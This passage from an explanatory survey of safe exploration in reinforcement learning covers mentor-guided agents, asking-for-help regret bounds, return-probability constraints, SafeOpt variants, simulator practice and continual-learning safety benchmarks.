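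In a simulation, agents moved around a grid of 100 squares. Some squares gave rewards, and about a fifth held traps that penalized an agent 30 points at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps and earned more than the mentor did. It also beat Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, which explored until they fell into traps.

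Mentee can still die, because a mistaken belief may lead it into a trap while it pursues reward. A supervisor who could spot every dangerous action in time would do better to veto those actions and otherwise leave the agent alone. But Cohen and colleagues expect that in complex environments, a mentor may be unable to recognise some dangerous sequences of actions and avoid them only because they are unfamiliar. The agent would then be safer watching what the mentor does than relying on a veto.

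### How much help an agent needs

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study how often an agent must ask for help to survive. In their model, the agent sees a situation at each step and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's chance of survival is the product of these probabilities. Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's.

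The agent never sees how dangerous an action was, so it can learn only by asking the mentor. It can reuse an answer because the model assumes "local generalization", meaning that copying what the mentor did in another situation adds a risk of at most *L* times the distance between the two situations.

In general, asking a mentor for help is not enough if the share of steps on which the agent asks falls to zero as its life gets longer. The agent's worst-case regret then approaches 1, which means that in the worst case the agent almost certainly dies where the mentor would certainly have survived.

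Suppose situations are points on a line from 0 to 1, *L* is 1, and the line is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is always safe, and knowing which one doesn't help in the next section. The other action has no risk at the edges of the section and a risk of 1 in 20,000 in the middle. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. A wrong guess has an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but the agent makes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of survival is at most about 1 in 75,000.

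The outcome is much better if the mentor's policy is learnable. The agent must know a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and a learner must be able to master that class when mistakes are harmless. A learner can do this if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which means a good learner makes at most a fixed number of wrong predictions if someone corrects it each time.

Plaut and his co-authors give an algorithm for this case. The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy, asks the mentor at random times, and lowers the weight of policies that disagree with the answers. Before taking an action, it also asks if the current situation is too far from every situation in which it knows the mentor took that action. The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the distance rule limits the danger of each one. As the agent's life gets longer, its regret and the share of steps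 on which it asks approach zero.

### Learning around traps

In 2019, Kosoy proved that a mentor can help an agent learn in an environment with traps. Kosoy's agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take it there. If the mentor never does anything unsafe and always has some chance of picking the best action, the agent's average regret goes to zero as it gives more weight to the distant future. The proof requires finitely many states and finitely many hypotheses about the world.

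In their 2025 paper on irreversible dynamics, Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states. The agent has to earn reward as well as avoid disaster, and nobody resets it. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state but then follows a separate path, so if the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent ends up in Hell, the agent's regret grows at every step.

They prove that the regret and the number of questions both grow no faster than *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)), up to logarithmic factors, where *T* is the number of steps and *n* is the number of features that describe a state. As a share of *T*, both approach zero, but very slowly. At that rate, ignoring constant factors, an agent asks questions on about 3% of a million steps if states have one feature, and on more than half if they have ten.

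The proof assumes that the mentor's policy and the effects of actions never change. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and can measure perfectly how unfamiliar that state is. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

### Can asking fade out if the world keeps changing?

These guarantees allow for new situations but assume the mentor's answer to a given situation stays the same. Suppose a doctor teaches an AI system which antibiotic to prescribe, and the bacteria later become resistant. A new patient who looks just like an earlier one now needs a different drug, but the system treats the case as familiar and doesn't ask the doctor. Its designers could add the date to each patient's description, but every new date would be unfamiliar, so the system would have to keep asking. If an answer stays reliable for only 100 patients, the system needs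 to ask at least once per 100 patients for as long as it runs.

Mentee's guarantee covers changing worlds if a computer program could calculate the probabilities of the changes. But Mentee defers to learn the rule of change, not the current state of the world. If it knows that a pump has a 1% chance of failing each day, it has nothing more to learn about the rule, even when it doesn't know whether the pump has failed today. It may check the pump itself if it expects the check to be worthwhile.

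The guarantee also assumes that the mentor acts only on the history that Mentee has seen. A mentor who learned of a new danger elsewhere would need a way to warn Mentee without waiting for a question.

The agent can therefore gradually stop asking if changes become rare or predictable, or if the mentor gives warnings without being asked. Otherwise it must keep asking, roughly as often as the answers go out of date. Even an agent that does exactly as well as its mentor may die from a danger that neither of them knows about.

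### Exploring with a way back

An agent can also explore for itself without going anywhere it can't return from. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) compare this to a novice flying a model helicopter low enough to land it safely by shutting it down. They require that if the agent is recalled at a random time, it can get home with probability at least δ. A single return plan must meet this requirement across all the maps the agent considers possible, because knowing that some route home exists isn't enough if the agent doesn't know which one it is.

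Their simplest test uses a grid of squares with heights from 1 to 5. The agent can drop any distance but climb only one level at a time. It sees the heights of neighbouring squares, and an unseen square is equally likely to have any height. Suppose the agent stands at height 3 beside a pit of height 1, and the only way out leads through an unseen square to more ground of height 3. The agent can get out only if the unseen square has height 2, so its chance of returning is 20%. If δ is 0.8, it must stay out of the pit. It may enter the pit if it first walks to where it can see the square and finds that its height is 2.

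Checking the condition exactly can take too much computing to be practical, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that is easier to check. On their grids, the stricter condition doubles the estimated risk, so the agent refuses some acceptable trips.

They also simulated a rover on terrain data from Mars. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but could climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. The table shows how much each version reduced its uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps.

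| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |

The rover with no requirement learned least, because it soon got stuck in a crater. Among the others, those that accepted more risk learned more.

Having a way back doesn't make each step safe, so an agent has to check both that a step is safe and that it can return afterward. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combines these conditions, and its simulated rover explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach. A version that checked only the safety of each step soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target.

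These methods need useful knowledge at the start. Moldovan and Abbeel's rover had height measurements from orbit that were accurate to about a quarter of a metre. Without them, the rover could not have distinguished a gentle slope from a cliff until it got close.

### Growing a safe set

SafeOpt, a method for tuning systems such as robot controllers, starts from settings that are known to be safe and works outwards. Suppose a machine is safe as long as some margin doesn't fall below zero, and moving the setting by one unit changes the margin by at most 2. At setting 0, the margin is 1, so every setting up to 0.5 must be safe. The agent tries 0.5 and measures a margin of 0.8, which makes everything up to 0.9 safe. At 0.9 it measures 0.3, which extends the safe set only to 1.05, so the steps get shorter as the margin shrinks.

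The full SafeOpt method also allows for noisy measurements, so it guarantees safety only with high probability. It must start with at least one safe setting and a reliable model of how much the margin can differ between settings. *GoSafe* (2021) explains that SafeOpt finds the best setting connected to the initial safe set. If settings from 1.1 to 2 are unsafe, the agent never reaches a better one at 3.

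The measurements that show a setting is safe can also go out of date. Suppose the margin at any setting may fall by up to 0.1 per step. The reading of 0.8 then guarantees a margin of only 0.7 one step later, and none after eight steps. To keep a setting in its safe set, the agent has to measure again there or nearby, so an agent that stays at its usual setting gradually stops knowing which alternatives are safe.

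Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, build this reasoning into a version called TVSafeOpt. At every step, it subtracts from each safety margin the most that margin could have fallen. They prove that if the designer knows a limit on how fast the margins can change, then with high probability every setting in the current safe set really is safe.

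TVSafeOpt stops if its safe set becomes empty. This can happen because no setting is safe any more or because the algorithm was too cautious in allowing for change. Stopping may be acceptable for an industrial machine that can shut down, but not for an aircraft in flight. The safety guarantee no longer holds if conditions suddenly change faster than the assumed limit.

A path home can also close while the agent is away. If it has a 0.1% chance of closing at each step, an agent that is away for 100 steps has a 9.5% chance of finding it closed. That risk would be acceptable with δ at 0.90 but not at 0.98, so an agent with the stricter requirement would have to stay closer to home.

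### Practising where failure is harmless

An agent can also run its trials in a simulator. An early example is *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015), in which Cully, Clune and colleagues simulated an undamaged six-legged robot and built a map of thousands of ways for it to walk. They then damaged the real robot. It tried a promising gait from the map, used the result to revise its predictions for similar gaits, and repeated this until it found one that worked well, usually in less than two minutes.

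The simulator didn't model the damage, but it produced enough different gaits that some of them still worked. Likewise, the designers of a waterworks could use a simulator to prepare ultraviolet treatment as a fallback, even if they had never thought of a resistant microbe. But they couldn't learn from the simulator that the microbe had arrived, whereas the robot could detect that it was moving badly.

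Cully's robot still had to make its last few trials in the real world, and people put it back at the start between trials. Papaspyros and co-authors (2016) later added safety constraints to the real trials, and Chatzilygeroudis and co-authors (2018) let a damaged robot recover without resets.

Some more recent systems, like the language model that Rentschler and Roberts trained, adapt using only the record in their memory. In *Test-Time Exploration With Safety Constraints*, Moeini (2025) trained such an agent to limit a safety cost while it adapts. The user sets a budget for this cost, and the agent acts more boldly when the budget is larger. However, the budget limits only the dangers that the cost measures, and the cost does not include a microbe that nobody has thought of.

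Expendable copies explore the real world, so they can find dangers that a simulator leaves out. In the earlier example of a hidden change, a test with a 10% risk of death was too dangerous for an agent to run every ten periods. If copies ran the ten tests instead, the agent would be safe and would lose about one copy on average, as long as it had a spare to repeat a failed test. But the copies must be exposed to the same change as the agent, and a test that can poison the whole reservoir is no safer when a copy runs it.

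### What happens to safety when the task changes

A system that keeps learning after training has to stay safe through each change. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues tested this with simulated robots in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026). A two-legged robot had to run within a speed limit while losing or regaining a leg every million simulation steps. A robot arm had to close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer in turn, without tipping a coffee mug in its way.

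The table shows averages over five runs. The safety cost measures speeding by the running robot and tilting of the mug by the arm. Forgetting is the reward lost when an old task returns, as a share of the reward the robot had gained by learning it. PPO is an ordinary learning method that ignores safety. CPO and CPPO-PID are designed to keep the safety cost below a limit. PPO+EWC protects the network weights that mattered most in earlier tasks, and Safe EWC also subtracts a penalty for unsafe behaviour from the reward.

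| Method | Runner: reward | Runner: forgetting | Runner: safety cost | Arm: success rate | Arm: safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 112,210 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 68,818 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 | 1% | 18,057 |
| PPO+EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 88% | 130,253 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 25,014 |

Safe EWC did well with the running robot. With a four-legged robot that lost two legs at a time, it had by far the lowest safety cost and earned about as much reward as the other safe methods. No method was both safe and useful with the arm, where safety costs varied so much between runs and tasks that small differences mean little.

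CPO's safety violations jumped when the arm's task switched from the faucet to the button, although the rule about the mug stayed the same, and they jumped again when the button task returned. Safe EWC avoided these jumps, but it completed only 14% of its tasks, compared with 85% for CPO. Coursey and colleagues conclude that future methods need to preserve safety constraints explicitly. They also tried giving less protection to weights associated with unsafe behaviour, but the runner's safety cost stayed at about 6,300.

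The experiment was easier than real life because the agents knew when each change happened and could break the safety rule many times and carry on. If tipping the mug had been fatal, CPO might not have survived until the button task returned.

Sometimes the safety rule has to change. A following distance that is safe in light traffic may be too short in heavy traffic. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) simulated a car merging onto a highway while traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise changed. A car without safety rules averaged 165 violations, one with fixed rules averaged 4.8, and one that adjusted its rules to current and predicted conditions averaged 1.6. The adjustable rules lowered the reward from 119 to 110.

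Tomashevskiy's method also estimates how fast the agent can adapt and tightens the rules if conditions seem likely to change faster than that. But the simulated car read the current conditions directly from the simulator, while a real car would have to infer them. An abrupt change of a kind the predictor cannot represent could leave the rules wrong when the car needs them.

### Who takes the risk?

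If nobody knows whether an action is safe, handing over the exploration exposes someone or something else to the danger. A mentor may already know the answer, usually because other people made mistakes finding it out. Otherwise the mentor has to experiment too. When a human surgeon takes over an unfamiliar case from an AI surgeon, the patient still bears most of the risk.

Exploring with a way back still puts the agent and its owner at some risk. A rover that is required to have only a 90% chance of returning may be lost one time in ten. Its owner can decide whether the map is worth that risk, but a self-driving car that explored on the same terms would also endanger people who never agreed to it.

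Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to raising children. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings safe enough that exploring might lead to a broken arm but not a broken neck, until the child can judge which unfamiliar things are too dangerous to try. An AI system can similarly explore in a simulator first, where nobody gets hurt. But its first users then face any dangers the simulator left out.
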